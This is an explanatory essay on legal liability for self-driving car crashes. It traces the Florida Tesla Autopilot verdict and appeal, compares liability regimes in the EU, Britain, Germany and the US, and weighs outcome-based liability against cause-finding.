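In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury set compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also held Tesla alone liable for $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

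Tesla (2025) asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a changed award. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026. *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (Stempel, 2026) quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support Tesla there. They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three features that weren't standard at the time: a block on using Autopilot on such roads, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that the last feature would cause more phantom braking and could lead to rear-end collisions.

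The warning about phantom braking is sound in general but less convincing for this crash. The lane ended at the junction, and Thadani and Siddiqui report that the video shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe. A car can brake for an object on its planned path without braking for every car parked at the roadside.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". If that means Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, well below the $200 million punitive award. If it means the full compensatory award, the limit would not reduce the punitive damages, which are only about 1.6 times that amount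 but 4.7 times Tesla's share.

The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A group of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, and Tesla was again blaming the crash on McGee's recklessness rather than on any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

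### How the law differs between countries

What Tesla owed in the Florida case depended on how the jury divided the blame between the driver and the company. Other legal systems would not start by dividing the blame. The table shows the main ways a bystander injured by a self-driving car can seek compensation.

| Place | Who pays the bystander | What the bystander must show |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, under the new product rules | The manufacturer | A defect, the harm and a link between them, though a court may presume some of this |
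| Great Britain | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |
| Germany | The car's keeper, normally through an insurer | That the operation of the car caused the injury |
| United States | Depends on the state and the facts | Usually carelessness or a defect |

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The 1985 directive still applies to cars sold before then. It is less clear how courts will treat an older car whose software the manufacturer replaces after that date.

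Suppose a robotaxi covered by the new directive brakes for a shadow and a passenger suffers whiplash. Once the passenger has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the passenger shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. A hard stop on an empty road is arguably such a malfunction.

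The directive also deals with evidence that is too technical to use. The court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the passenger shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The directive's introductory text says a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with images showing that there really was a pedestrian.

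In the EU, a third party's share of the blame doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court there had found the Tesla defective, it could have held the company liable for all the compensation instead of 33%, leaving Tesla to recover some of it from McGee. The total would probably have been much smaller, though, because European courts award lower damages and seldom award punitive ones.

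Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving car has an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the car drives. The government can fine this company or suspend the car's authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, which counters the tendency Elish describes. Self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so the Act depends on some form of reference driver.

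The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. It makes the insurer pay the injured person first and then lets it claim the money back from whoever was responsible, so the injured person doesn't have to wait while experts argue about the software. The government has planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

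German law makes a car's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, up to a maximum amount. Under a 2021 amendment on driverless cars, a car that can't avoid endangering one person or another must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age, so it can't steer towards an 80-year-old to spare an 8-year-old. The number of people isn't a personal characteristic, and a government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries could be justified.

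To check whether a learned planner follows this rule, an inspector would have to re-run the same scene with only the pedestrian's age changed, and the result could still be hard to classify. If the car brakes later for children because its cameras recognise them less reliably, the children are in more danger even though nobody has weighed one life against another. The same amendment requires the keeper to store data on near-accidents and unplanned swerves as well as crashes, which partly covers the emergency stops that other recorders miss.

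In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, while the states decide who may operate vehicles and mostly decide who pays after a crash. Meeting federal safety standards doesn't protect a manufacturer from claims under state law. The states differ on who counts as the driver. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could file it again, according to Electrek.

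### The case for judging outcomes

Some lawyers and engineers think manufacturers can be held liable without any explanation of the network. American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that manufacturers of highly automated cars pay for injuries arising from the cars' operation, whether or not anyone proves a defect. William Widen, another law professor, and Philip Koopman have proposed treating the computer as a driver, so that the manufacturer would be liable if a human who drove the same way would have been careless.

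Under both proposals, the company is responsible for what its car did. Courts have always judged human drivers without inspecting their brains, and a pedestrian's injury is the same whatever the network computed. Basing responsibility on the outcome also means that a plausible but false explanation of the manoeuvre can't change who is responsible.

A rule that required victims to explain what went wrong would also reward companies for building systems that nobody can explain. Suppose a fault injures ten people a year, at a cost of $500,000 each, and fixing it would cost $2 million a year. If the company has to pay for every injury, leaving the fault alone costs it $5 million a year, so it will want to find and fix it. If only one victim in five can prove what went wrong inside the network, the company pays $1 million a year and saves money by doing nothing. The company has the logs and the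 engineers, so it makes sense for the company to pay when nobody can explain the fault.

Judging the car against a human driver requires deciding which human driver to use, and the Santa Monica crash showed that the verdict can depend on that choice. Abraham and Rabin's rule avoids that choice, but it makes companies pay for some crashes that no driver could have prevented. Companies would pass this cost on in the price of the car or the ride. That may be acceptable, since passengers would in effect be buying insurance for the people around them.

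### The case for finding the cause

The opposing argument is that nobody can tell a defect from bad luck without knowing what caused the crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps out so late that even an excellent driver would have hit them. A self-driving car that hits them passes the test. But its software may have failed to recognise the pedestrian at all, and the same failure could cause a crash next time, even if there is room to stop. In the Cruise crash, the first impact might have looked like bad luck, but the car dragged the pedestrian because of a software error that could have happened again.

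It is also hard to know whether a repair has worked if nobody knows what was broken. Suppose a fault causes one serious crash every 10 million km on average, and the company releases an update. If the update did nothing, the chance of driving a distance *d* without another such crash is:

P(no crash) = e^(−*d* / 10 million km)

If an update fails to fix a fault that causes one crash per 10 million km on average, there is still a 37% chance that the cars will drive the next 10 million km without such a crash. A clean record over that distance is therefore weak evidence that the update worked. The chance falls to 5% only after about 30 million km. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would need five months to cover that distance, and the public would be exposed to the fault during that time if the update had failed. If engineers know that the car misreads dark shapes beside vans,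 they can test thousands of such scenes before releasing the update.

Waymo's trouble with school buses, which continued after a software fix, suggests that this isn't only a theoretical worry.

Supporters of outcome-based liability can reply that paying victims and repairing software are separate jobs, so an insurer can pay while investigators look for the cause. Britain does roughly this, and it answers most of the objection as far as compensation is concerned. It doesn't help with needless stops that injure nobody, because there is no victim to pay and so little financial pressure to investigate. A fault can therefore persist through hundreds of harmless stops before one injures someone, such as a motorcyclist following the car.

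Investigators also don't have to explain every number in the network to find a cause. Exponent traced the dragging in the Cruise crash to a misclassified collision without explaining the network itself, which was enough to identify a response that engineers could change and test. A cause is useful for repair once engineers can use it to predict in which other scenes the car will fail.

To decide whether a company deserves punishment, a court needs different evidence, showing what its managers and engineers knew and what they did about it. In Benavides, that evidence included McGee's strikeouts and years of public claims about Autopilot. Even a perfect explanation of why the car failed to brake wouldn't have shown whether anyone at Tesla had been reckless.
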